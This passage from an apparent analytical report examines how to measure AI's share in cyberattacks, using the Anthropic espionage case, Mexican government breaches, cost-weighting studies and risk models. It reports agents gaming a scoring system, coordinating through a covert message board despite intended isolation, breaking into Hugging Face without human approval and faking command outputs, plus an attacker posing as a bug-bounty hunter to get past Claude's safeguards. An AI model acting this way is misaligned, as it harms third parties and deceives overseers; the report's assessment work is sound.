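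Capability tests rarely measure false claims. A program that checks for a flag gives no credit for a false report of success, but doesn't penalize it either. Assessors could record how often an agent claims a success that the machines' logs don't confirm, and how much of its remaining budget it then uses acting on the claim.

### Criticism of the evidence

Outsiders can't check most of the entries in the table. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained on LinkedIn that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as internet addresses, that other companies could use to look for the same attackers. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared them privately. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, thought the disclosure was valuable but noted that nobody outside knew how often people had intervened, how reliable the AI's output was, or which tasks ordinary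 tools could have done as well. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* adds that Anthropic didn't name any of the hacking tools, and quotes a specialist who wanted the usual list of ATT&CK techniques, which was missing.

Beaumont also objected that the techniques were all off the shelf. Anthropic agrees that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. This affects how to read "AI" in the execution column. When a conventional scanner searches a network, the AI only chooses the scan and interprets its output, and a script might have done some of that.

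These objections mean that the account's most detailed claims depend on the word of one company, which also sells the model, but they don't show that the account is wrong.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. People set the agents' original task, but no person chose Hugging Face as a target or approved any step of the attack.

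OpenAI's staff had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym with safeguards switched off. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) traced the intrusion for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that many agents looked for ways to trick the scoring system because their tasks were impossible to solve through the intended flaw. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, communicated through a message board that one of them had created in a software repository. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

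The agents divided the phases among themselves:

- Target selection: the agent that started the message board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked the others for credentials.
- Credential access: a different agent found working credentials exposed on the internet on 10 July.
- Initial access: the agent that had found the credentials made a Hugging Face server disclose files the next morning. That afternoon, another agent ran its own commands on a server.
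- Lateral movement and privilege escalation: several agents acted as coordinators and assigned others to separate parts of the work. According to OpenAI, the agents went from one compromised worker to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.
- Exfiltration: agents copied private data and four private code repositories.

Agents also did some of the checking that people had done in Anthropic's case. After one agent reported that it could read files on the server, another reproduced the result and posted it, and hundreds then joined in. Running many agents may replace part of the human checking, although the difference could also be due to these models being newer.

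"AI" is too vague an entry for this case. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the main chain of the attack to the research model. Sol agents repeated one of the exploits and read some private data, but the case doesn't show that Sol could have carried out the intrusion alone. Wijk and colleagues also think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a long time.

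The table needs a row for the people who run the AI system and can stop it, as well as for the attackers, because their decisions can affect whether an intrusion happens. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were already using a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. This advice involved no hacking, but different advice might have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI took the repository offline on 5 July, after an outage, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July with some new restrictions. It acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

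The length of the attack is poor evidence of how long the agents could have continued. Early on 12 July, many of them stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that an AI analysis had identified as the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, a week before OpenAI connected its own agents with the intrusion.

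### What each record of the attack can show

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the intrusion on 16 July as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company didn't yet know which model was responsible. Its description turned out to be largely right, but a victim's logs alone can't establish that. They show how fast and how often the attacker acted, but a person who approved each phase might have left no trace in them.

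Dividing credit by the number of actions can also make a crucial discovery look unimportant. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily totals from Hugging Face's reconstruction, which add up to about 17,600 actions. Only 6% took place on 10 July, the day an agent found the credentials, compared with 44% on 11 July.

The agents' own records are much better evidence of who planned what, and Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 of them, including the agents' reasoning. But OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the published account. The records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse them. They found errors in its work. About 7% of the records contained commands or outputs the agents had faked, although all the fakes the investigators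 found were small tests. The broad division of labour is well supported, but details such as which agents were the main coordinators are less certain.

### The Mexican government breaches

A person and AI divided the work differently in a campaign against the Mexican government, each carrying out parts of the attack. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026) summarises an investigation by the security company Gambit Security. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, the attacker broke into at least nine public bodies, took over hundreds of internal systems and stole about 150 gigabytes of data. He combined manual techniques with AI automation, and presented his requests to Claude as part of a bug bounty, a scheme in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws.

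In Anthropic's espionage case, people mostly worked between the phases, approving and checking. In the Mexican government case, human and AI work was mixed within the attack, so the execution column would often need two entries. Published summaries disagree on how many people were involved. Expert Insights describes a solo hacker, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* refers to a small group. An assessor would need to settle that before estimating how much labour the AI saved.

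### Comparison with published measures of autonomy

*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, defines a threshold that an AI system reaches by conducting campaigns at the level of today's top criminal or state-affiliated groups, through every phase and without meaningful human direction. The definition also describes attacks lasting weeks or months against well-defended networks.

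Anthropic's case falls short because people chose the targets and controlled the transitions between phases. The Mexican case also falls short, because a person did part of the hacking. The Hugging Face intrusion comes closest because no person directed it, but it lasted only days and the agents depended on OpenAI to run them.

Booz Allen's intrusion score measures unaided progress, so it can't represent Anthropic's case well. Claude worked in nearly every phase, but if the software had waited for human approval, an unaided run would have ended at the first approval step. Booz Allen describes the Hugging Face intrusion as a model completing the kill chain autonomously. The description is right about the lack of human direction, but it omits that hundreds of agents running on two models shared the work. Booz Allen tests each model alone, so its scores don't measure what such a group could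 do.

The phase-by-phase table distinguishes between an AI that needs a person to plan, one that needs a person to check its claims, and one whose operator merely wants to approve the theft. Neither of the two measures does this. Readers can also compare the table with results from tests that supply a plan or let the agent work alone.

### Cases that nobody sees

AI providers see only the traffic to their own models, so Anthropic would have misjudged the AI's share if the operators also worked by hand or used another company's model. In the Mexican case, the attacker used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so neither company could fill in the table from its own records alone.

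Attackers who run a downloadable model on their own computers don't appear in any provider's records. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she would have expected a Chinese state group to build its own system rather than use Anthropic's, because Anthropic was likely to notice the attack. She suspected that the group wanted attention. Published cases probably underrepresent attackers who tried to hide their use of AI.

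Failed campaigns are also easy to miss. If an agent tries to exploit the wholesaler's portal and gets nowhere, the wholesaler may never notice, and the provider may see nothing worth reporting. Published cases can therefore show that AI has completed a phase, but not how often it succeeds. Even in Anthropic's case, where attackers targeted about 30 organisations and only a handful of intrusions succeeded, the company doesn't break down the failures by phase. Assessors could compare such a breakdown with the phases in which agents fail during tests.

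## Weighting phases by what they cost attackers

A table showing who carried out each phase gives every phase one row, although one phase may take an attacker an hour and another several months. AI helps attackers more if it takes over the long phases, so an assessor may want to weight each phase's score by the resources it requires. The best-known work on this is by Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025).

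They argue that the main danger of AI in cyberattacks is that it could make them far cheaper. Some phases take months of expert work, which has kept most criminals from carrying out complex attacks, and AI could make those phases cheap. To track the change, they suggest that assessors follow the cost of a basket of typical attacks, much as statisticians measure inflation by following the price of a basket of typical purchases.

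### The cost survey

To fill the basket, Rodriguez and colleagues analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries, together with records of past incidents. They chose seven types of attack:

- phishing
- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a service with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which secretly intercept communications
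- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a web application's input
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws the software's maker doesn't know about
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages that other people open

One of their criteria was how much AI might help with an attack, so this basket probably shows a larger effect of AI than a random sample of attacks would.

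The cost figures are based on 13 exceptionally high-impact attacks from 2010 or later, including the WannaCry ransomware outbreak, the Equifax breach and Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Ten offensive security experts at Google each assessed two attacks, so that seven attacks had two assessors and six had only one. For every stage of the Cyber Kill Chain, the experts read what the attackers had done and estimated how many days a median-skilled Google expert would need to repeat it without AI, plus any direct expenses. They then reviewed one another's reasoning, and those who shared an attack could revise their figures.

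The researchers converted working time to dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year and calculated each phase's share of the total. They called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's estimated resources.

| Phase | Average share of cost | Average cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 35.9% | $206,700 | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19.2% | $44,800 | 7 |
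| Actions on objectives | 17.6% | $525,000 | 5 |
| Exploitation | 9.8% | $19,300 | 4 |
| Delivery | 8.3% | $15,800 | 4 |
| Command and control | 6.4% | $17,300 | 3 |
| Installation | 3.2% | $8,300 | 2 |

The seven shares are probably averages over all 13 attacks, because they add up to almost exactly 100%. Rodriguez and colleagues mention averaging over the attacks in which a phase was a bottleneck, but that would make every share at least 10%, and four are lower.

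The 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which spies hid a backdoor in an update to widely used network software to gain access to its customers, has a large effect on the results. Without it, the average share for actions on objectives falls from 17.6% to 11.0%, and the average cost falls from $525,000 to $16,500. Because SolarWinds is only one of 13 attacks, a change in share that large implies that this phase made up about 97% of its estimated cost.

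Averaging shares at least gives each attack equal influence. If an assessor added up the dollar averages instead, actions on objectives would account for 63% of the cost and weaponization for only 25%, mostly because of SolarWinds.

The 10% threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. With seven phases, an equal split would give each about 14%, so a phase can cost less than average and still be a bottleneck. The result also depends on how the attack is divided into phases. If an assessor replaced the "actions on objectives" phase with five ATT&CK tactics of equal cost, each would average 3.5%, and a bottleneck in the original analysis could disappear without any change in the attack.

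### The test of Gemini 2.0 Flash

Rodriguez and colleagues then selected 50 unpublished capture-the-flag tasks that tested skills needed in the bottleneck phases. The tasks came from Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. An experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had 30 turns per task, with one command per turn. It solved 11 tasks: both trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy, 4 of 28 medium and 1 of 12 hard.

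| Skill | Solve rate | Implied number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Operational security (avoiding detection and identification) | 40% | 6 of 15 |
| Malware development | 30% | 3 of 10 |
| Reconnaissance | 11.1% | 1 of 9 |
| Vulnerability exploitation | 6.25% | 1 of 16 |

The last column is an inference. If each task belongs to one skill, these are the only whole numbers that fit the percentages, the 50 tasks and the 11 solutions. The rates for reconnaissance and exploitation would then each be based on one success.

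The model often used command options that were wrong or didn't exist, and it repeated failed approaches with minor changes. Rodriguez and colleagues suggested that it did better at operational security because those tasks relied less on long sequences of exact commands. They concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

That conclusion is out of date. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hard tasks and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, two of them through unintended shortcuts. Google DeepMind made between 10 and 200 attempts at each task and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded, so part of the rise since Gemini 2.0 Flash may come from more generous testing. Gemini 3 Pro failed all 13 tasks in a new set that simulated complete attacks, so an assessor who had only the older tasks would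 have thought it much closer to carrying out an intrusion than the new set suggests.

### The claim about neglected phases

Rodriguez and colleagues see significant potential for AI in reconnaissance, evasion and persistence, which they think earlier tests neglected. Their evidence is a review of those tests, many of which were capture-the-flag collections or narrow benchmarks, such as one for gaining higher privileges on Linux. They don't count how many tests cover each phase, but the gaps in later suites for whole intrusions support their claim.

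The evidence of potential is weaker, consisting largely of the 40% score for operational security and reports of attackers asking AI for help. Later results don't suggest that evasion is especially easy for AI, since GPT-6 Astra did much worse on Irregular's evasion tasks than on its other atomic tasks.

The cost survey supports only part of the claim. Reconnaissance has the second-largest share, but persistence falls mainly under installation, the cheapest phase, and evasion has no phase of its own. Rodriguez and colleagues link both mainly to installation and command and control, which together account for less than 10% of the cost. The better reason to test evasion and persistence is that an attacker who fails at either can lose everything spent on the earlier phases.

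### Calculating the saving

The framework is meant to produce a "cost differential score" for each model, but Rodriguez and colleagues give no formula for it. A simple one multiplies each phase's share of the cost, w, by the fraction of that phase's cost that AI removes, r, and adds up the results:

S = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₇r₇

S is the share of an attack's total cost that AI saves. If AI eliminated the cost of exploitation and changed nothing else, S would be 9.8%, and the same budget would pay for about 1.1 times as many attacks. If AI cut the costs of weaponization and reconnaissance by 80% each, S would be 0.8 × (35.9% + 19.2%), or about 44%, and the same budget would pay for 1.8 times as many attacks.

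The saving on a particular attack can be very different from these averages. In the SolarWinds case, all the phases before actions on objectives made up only about 3% of the estimated cost, so the same 80% cuts would have saved less than 3% of the total.

An assessor can't use a test's success rate as r, because r also depends on what it costs to run the AI and check its work. Suppose it costs $10,000 for a person to research a target. An AI attempt costs $100, and having a person check the result costs $1,000. If the attempt failed, the person does the whole job. With a 50% success rate, the expected cost is $100 + $1,000 + $5,000 = $6,100, so r is 39%. With a 90% success rate, the expected cost is $2,100 and r is 79%. False claims of success can therefore be expensive even when a person catches them all.

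An assessor may also be unsure which phase's share of the cost to use. In their chart of techniques, Rodriguez and colleagues put exploiting a public-facing application under weaponization, but SQL injection and memory exploitation under exploitation. An agent that wrote exploits at no cost could save up to 36% of the total cost if that work counts as weaponization, but at most 10% if it counts as exploitation. The assessor has to decide which phase includes exploit development before asking experts what each phase costs.

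Cost can still distinguish AI models when success rates no longer do. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reports that models are becoming too capable for existing tests of hacking skill. For instance, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra were equally successful on Zero Energy, but the median run cost less than half as much with GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Problems with the weights

Ten experts from one company are a small and fairly uniform group, and the attacks they assessed are very different from most cybercrime. The wholesaler's attackers used a published flaw and could have bought their foothold, so weaponization would probably take much less than 36% of their budget. Famous attacks suit Google DeepMind's study of catastrophic risk, but they don't provide weights for ordinary ransomware.

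The experts also knew which actions had worked, so they estimated the cost of repeating them. This leaves out much of what the original attackers may have spent on abandoned plans and failed exploits. If those costs were concentrated in reconnaissance and weaponization, the survey underweights both phases.

Using one salary for all the work is also a problem, because an exploit developer may earn far more than someone who sends phishing emails. Raising or lowering the salary for everyone would hardly change each phase's share of the total cost, but using different salaries could. A salary of $500,000 is about $250 an hour, while *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), which compares AI and human experts at drawing attack graphs, uses a deliberately conservative rate of $45. If labour cost $250 an hour for weaponization and $45 for every other phase, weaponization's share would rise from 36% to about 76%,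 assuming that nearly all the costs were labour.

Labour costs can also differ greatly from market prices. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a study of how AI affects the economics of software flaws, brokers pay millions of dollars for exploit chains against modern phones and browsers. A criminal who has to buy such a chain pays much more than the survey's average weaponization cost of $206,700.

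Most importantly, a phase's cost doesn't necessarily reflect its importance. Copying the payroll, for example, is cheap but essential in the attack graph for the wholesaler. The formula also treats every barrier as an expense. AI might make an attack possible for a beginner who can't write an exploit and doesn't know anyone who can, and a percentage saving can't describe that change.

Detection also matters. *Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation Using MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data* (2021) models an attack in which each step has its own difficulty and its own chance of detection. Improving detection at different steps sometimes had unpredictable effects on the attacker's success. In one outcome, the attacker spent most of the time trying to regain a foothold and rarely achieved anything. An AI that was good at keeping access could help that attacker a lot, even though installation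 has a weight of only 3.2%.

### Listing the resources behind each cost

*Breaking the Cyber Kill Chain by Modelling Resource Costs* (Haga, Meland and Sindre, 2020) estimates costs in more detail. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on this work when they divided attacks into phases and asked for cost ranges instead of single figures.

Haga and colleagues draw a small tree for each stage of the Kill Chain, with branches for the resources the attacker needs, such as skills, equipment, software, a password or a bribed insider. As in an attack tree, the attacker needs every resource but only one of the alternatives for each. Every alternative has a cost range and a confidence value between 0 and 1. Adding up the costs of the cheapest alternatives gives the attack's minimum cost, and adding up those of the most expensive gives its maximum.

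Their example is an attack on the electronic chart system that a ship's crew uses to navigate. To study the system, the attacker can buy a unit for $10,000 to $30,000 or run a cheaper software simulation. Delivery averaged only 8.3% of the cost in Google DeepMind's survey, but here it is expensive because the system has no internet connection and the attacker has to get onto the ship's bridge or bribe an insider. A single defence can thus make a normally cheap phase expensive.

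Comparing alternatives also shows when a saving measured in a test wouldn't lower attackers' costs. Suppose the wholesaler's attackers can buy a foothold for $500 or pay $3,000 for an exploit. If AI cuts the price of the exploit to $1,000, a test of exploit development will show a saving of two thirds, but the attackers will still buy the foothold and save nothing. AI lowers their costs only if it makes the exploit cheaper than $500.

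Haga and colleagues' method also has weaknesses. They calculate an attack's overall confidence value by averaging the values for each resource's alternatives and multiplying the averages together. An attack that needs twenty resources, each with a confidence of 0.9, would get an overall confidence of only 0.12, so the value is better for comparing attacks of similar size than as a probability. The cost ranges in the ship example are their own estimates. They found that comparing an attack's cost with an attacker's wealth was not very useful, so their software also accounts for the attacker's skill, time, access and willingness to break the law.

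### Updating the weights as AI makes phases cheaper

After AI sharply cuts a phase's cost, the phase's old weight overstates how much attackers would save from further progress on it. The new weight is the phase's remaining cost divided by the remaining cost of the whole attack, or w(1 − r) ÷ (1 − S). The table applies this formula to the example in which AI cuts the cost of weaponization and reconnaissance by 80%.

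| Phase | Original share | Share after the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 35.9% | 12.8% |
| Reconnaissance | 19.2% | 6.8% |
| Actions on objectives | 17.6% | 31.2% |
| Exploitation | 9.8% | 17.4% |
| Delivery | 8.3% | 14.7% |
| Command and control | 6.4% | 11.4% |
| Installation | 3.2% | 5.7% |

Actions on objectives are now the most expensive phase, and the average for reconnaissance has fallen below the 10% line. A second 80% cut to the same two phases would save only 16% of the remaining cost, compared with 44% the first time. Eliminating exploitation would now save 17% instead of 10%. An assessor who kept the 2025 weights would therefore still concentrate on weaponization, even though the largest possible savings are now in the later phases.

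A phase may also need to be split. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* argues that AI makes it cheaper to read unfamiliar code, suggest possible flaws and produce test cases, but that the price of a working exploit chain doesn't simply fall to the cost of running the model. If finding flaws became almost free while building dependable chains stayed expensive, a single r for weaponization would hide the difference.

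Attackers' costs can also rise. Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026. The model Mythos had identified 271 of the bugs fixed in one release, Firefox 150. If such work makes it harder to find flaws that attackers can use, r for that part of weaponization could be negative for some attackers.

Recalculated weights still assume that attackers keep using the same mix of attacks. Suppose two kinds of attack each cost $10,000, and AI lowers the cost of the first to $2,000 and the second to $9,000. The cost of a basket with one of each falls by 45%, but an attacker who can switch entirely to the first kind saves 80%. Statisticians update their baskets because shoppers switch to cheaper goods, and assessors need to update theirs because attackers can switch to cheaper attacks.

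Attackers may also choose different victims. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a prototype in which a language model runs a ransomware attack for about $0.70 in model fees per run at GPT-5 prices, excluding other expenses such as a foothold bought from a broker. The paper argues that such low costs would make it profitable to attack small organisations that gangs once ignored. If an attack on the wholesaler had cost $20,000 and was expected to bring in a $15,000 ransom, a 44% saving would turn a $5,000 loss into a $3,800 profit. The number of attacks could then rise to far more than the 1.8 times that the same budget would allow, because companies that had been unprofitable to attack would become targets.

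## Combining the scores into an overall risk judgment

Cost shares show where AI could save attackers the most, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to judge the model's overall risk. This requires combining scores from different phases, and which of two models looks more dangerous can depend on the rule used to combine them.

### Average, minimum and product

Suppose two agents take the same four tests: exploiting the wholesaler's portal, finding a password, getting into the file server and copying the payroll. The uneven agent scores 0.9 on three tests and 0.1 on the fourth. The even agent scores 0.6 on all four.

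| Rule | Uneven agent (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1) | Even agent (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Product | 0.07 | 0.13 |

The average assumes that strength in one phase makes up for weakness in another. This is reasonable if a criminal uses the AI only where it helps and does the rest himself, and if the four phases take about the same amount of work. In that case, the uneven agent would save him more work. The average is a poor guide to the risk from an agent working alone, because it gets no payroll if it fails at any of the four phases.

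Taking the minimum of the phase scores treats the lowest score as the success rate for the whole attack. If every phase is necessary, the minimum is an upper limit on the actual success rate, because an agent can't complete an attack without completing the hardest phase. The two are equal only if every run that gets past the hardest phase also gets past the others.

Multiplying the scores assumes that success in one phase doesn't affect the chance of success in the next. Without that assumption, the even agent could complete anywhere from 0% to 60% of its attacks, and the uneven agent from 0% to 10%. Separate test scores therefore can't establish which agent completes more attacks, although the even agent probably does.

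The ranking also depends on what the attacker can buy. If the uneven agent's weak phase is exploiting the portal and the criminals buy their foothold from a broker instead, only the other three phases count. The uneven agent's product rises to 0.73 and the even agent's to 0.22.

A missing test has a similar effect. Without the test on which the uneven agent scored 0.1, its average and minimum would both be 0.90 and its product 0.73. Leaving a phase untested is equivalent to giving it the mean of the other scores when averaging, a score no lower than the weakest of them when taking the minimum, and a score of 1, meaning certain success, when multiplying.

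### SaferAI's risk models

Even an accurate success rate is only one factor in the risk, which also depends on how many attackers there are, how often they try and how much damage they do. In December 2025, a group led by the AI risk organisation SaferAI (Murray et al.) published models that multiply these four factors to estimate annual damage. The models cover nine scenarios, from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to a state agency that steals missile designs.

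Each scenario includes only the ATT&CK tactics where failure would ruin the attack, so the attacker has to succeed at all of them. To estimate the effect of AI, experts use benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they estimate how likely an attacker would be to succeed at a given step with an AI that can solve that task and all the easier ones, along with a lowest and a highest plausible value.

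The ransomware scenario for small and medium-sized companies resembles the attack on the wholesaler. Criminal groups of about ten people target companies with 75 to 250 employees. They exploit a known flaw in a public-facing application, copy the company's data and encrypt its machines.

The table shows the most likely value for each factor. A language model playing five cybersecurity experts produced the estimates for attacks with AI. "Late-2025 AI" means the best models of October 2025, and the last column is for an AI that can solve the hardest tasks in both benchmarks. Discovery, collection, command and control, and exfiltration keep their original values because the method uses new estimates only for steps that succeed less than 85% of the time without AI. The success rates and annual damage come from multiplying the values above them.

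| Factor | Without AI | Late-2025 AI | AI that solves the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Execution | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Impact | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| The four other steps together | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| Whole attack succeeds | 6.4% | 10% | 13% |
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
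| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Damage per successful attack | $0.82 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Annual damage | about $100 million | about $250 million | about $560 million |

With late-2025 AI, the factor for the execution step rises by 22% and no other factor rises by more than about a fifth, but annual damage more than doubles because the increases multiply. Execution drops slightly in the last column, which makes little sense because a more capable AI should be at least as helpful. Murray and colleagues noticed that their simulated experts sometimes gave lower estimates for harder tasks.

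The inputs are rough even for the case without AI. Murray and colleagues estimated ten groups by starting with about 700 criminals and gangs that use rented ransomware, then multiplying by a series of assumed shares, such as the 40% that both steal and encrypt data. Their plausible range is 1 to 40 groups. For attempts per year, they had three estimates, 150, 350 and 400, and chose 200. The two higher estimates already assumed that about 10% of attacks succeed, so the factors aren't fully independent.

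Murray and colleagues account for this uncertainty by running a simulation 100,000 times. Each run picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range and multiplies the values. With late-2025 AI, 90% of the results for annual damage fall between $9 million and $1.7 billion, and the distribution peaks at $103 million.

That peak is almost the same as the $102 million that Murray and colleagues calculate for attacks without AI, but comparing the two would wrongly suggest that AI made no difference. The $102 million comes from multiplying the most likely values. In the simulation, one low draw lowers the whole product, so the peak is well below what the same multiplication would give.

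### What the models found and where they are weak

Late-2025 AI increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in the amateur's email fraud. None of the four main factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios. The expected damage fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues suggest two reasons. The simulated experts thought that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. They also often gave much narrower ranges than the original ones, a fault of the method that lowered the averages.

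Nine human experts also made estimates for the small-company scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts therefore expected a much larger increase in total damage, and the table above probably understates what they would predict. The other eight scenarios have no human estimates of AI's effect.

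The most serious weakness is the link to test results. The models use only two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench tests whether an agent can detect, exploit or repair real flaws from schemes that pay for bug reports, and it is a reasonable basis for estimating initial access. For lateral movement, Murray and colleagues use Cybench because a few of its tasks involve several servers, although they admit that neither benchmark is a good fit. They also use Cybench for ransom negotiations because its cryptography tasks give some indication of how well an attacker could encrypt files, but that has little to do with persuading a company to pay.

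*Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an online discussion of the approach, calls the reliance on two benchmarks "probably the main limitation" and mentions plans to add cyber ranges and analysis of agents' transcripts. The need for these additions has grown since 2025 because leading models now solve nearly all of Cybench, and the factors linked to it can't reflect further progress.

A risk model may have no separate step for an untested phase. The small-company scenario, for example, has none for defence evasion, because Murray and colleagues assume that the success rates of the other steps already include getting past defences. This avoids counting evasion twice, but neither benchmark has defenders who respond to an attack. A higher Cybench score can therefore raise the estimate for lateral movement without any evidence that the AI has become better at avoiding detection.

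Murray and colleagues also leave out defenders' responses to AI, assume that attackers have full access to the model's abilities, and treat each step as either a complete success or failure. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their models are more useful for finding which estimates matter most and where experts disagree.

### Berkeley's proposal for Bayesian networks

SaferAI's models are a simple form of Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect uncertain facts and each fact's probability depends on the facts leading to it. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity propose using such networks to decide when an AI model's cyber risk becomes intolerable.

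They criticise existing thresholds for relying on capability benchmarks or narrow threat scenarios. Their networks would also draw on red-team exercises and evidence about real attacks, and assessors would update the probabilities as new information came in. Their worked example, phishing, covers convincing messages, personal targeting and automated infrastructure. It also includes the countermeasures that AI makes possible, which SaferAI's models leave out.

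A network can also represent why success in different phases is correlated. In the earlier example, an agent succeeds at each of two steps 90% of the time on one computer network and 10% of the time on another. If the assessor doesn't know which computer network the agent is attacking, success at the first step raises the chance that it is the easy one from 50% to 90%, and the chance of success at the second step from 50% to 82%. An assessor can't use SaferAI's simpler network to calculate how success at one tactic changes the chance of success at another.

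Every arrow needs a number, though, and nobody has measured it for most phases. Jackson and colleagues offer a method for setting a threshold but don't propose a specific one. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* notes that few published models explain how AI's cyber capabilities might lead to harm, and presents an initial model for worms (programs that spread by themselves) that destroy data.

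### SOLVE+ and the difficulty of a scenario

A success rate means little unless readers know how hard the test was. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* presents a method for rating how hard a multi-stage scenario would be for people. Before testing any AI, the designers divide the scenario into steps and rate each one, usually from 0 to 10, on five capabilities: vulnerability research, exploit development, intelligence gathering, social engineering and operational security. They also rate the whole scenario on planning and orchestration, which Irregular's earlier taxonomy left out.

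Written descriptions guide the ratings. For example, on the scale for how widely the attacker has to search, a task that supplies the target's exact address scores 0, a single scan of a known address scores 1, and a hardened target that actively obstructs reconnaissance scores 10.

The score for a step with capability ratings c₁ to c₅ is:

step score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + … + e^c₅ − 4)

Each extra point stands for roughly 2.7 times as much difficulty, so the highest rating largely determines the result. Subtracting 4 keeps capabilities rated zero from adding anything to the score. A step rated 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for operational security scores 3.2, and a step with two ratings of 3.0 scores 3.7.

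The same kind of formula combines n step scores, s₁ to sₙ, with the planning rating, P:

scenario score = P ÷ 5 + ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1))

Irregular applied this method to a ten-step exercise that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense based on APT29, a Russian espionage group. The hardest step, lateral movement, scored 3.4, in the "easy" band (0 to 3.9). The whole scenario scored 5.4, in the "medium" band (4.0 to 6.9). Planning's rating of 4.2 contributed 0.84 points, and most of the remaining increase over the hardest step came from combining ten steps. An average of the step scores could not have exceeded 3.4.

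SOLVE+ doesn't measure how well an AI performs. The APT29 scenario's score is 5.4 whether an agent completes it once in ten attempts or every time, so readers need the success rate as well. Irregular suggests that the score can also indicate uplift, since a model that completes an expert-level step gives its user an expert's ability at that step. That inference holds only if the model completes the step reliably.

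The ratings may also misjudge how hard a task is for AI. GPT-6 Astra did better on Irregular's Hard FrontierCyber challenges than on its Medium ones, so the challenges that experts expect to be harder aren't always harder for an AI. SOLVE+ excludes ordinary programming, including the programming part of malware development. Irregular calls SOLVE+ an early version, and its limit of two points for planning is a current best estimate.

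### How companies set their thresholds

AI companies generally don't publish a formula for combining test results. Their safety policies describe capability levels, and their staff judge whether the evidence shows a model has reached one. The wording of a level can still favour one way of combining scores.

A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level if it can either develop exploits for unknown flaws or carry out new kinds of complete attack. To show that a model is below this level, OpenAI needs evidence that it can do neither, so a low average score or a very weak result in one phase isn't enough.

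This affected the decision on GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out that the model had critical capabilities. Because of this uncertainty, OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached the critical level.

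The evidence mostly concerns the first condition. Besides the browser exploit described earlier, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and, within 12 hours, used one to gain full control from an ordinary account. The supervising experts were not allowed to give it ideas. OpenAI also tested Astra on 22 programs of kinds the company uses internally, all but one of which had previously unknown flaws. Astra broke into ten of them, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, broke into one.

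Irregular judged that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's conclusion, but the two companies tested different systems and may mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI's definition also requires success against "many" systems without saying how many. Astra's evasion score of 52% doesn't count against the designation, because the first condition doesn't include avoiding detection.

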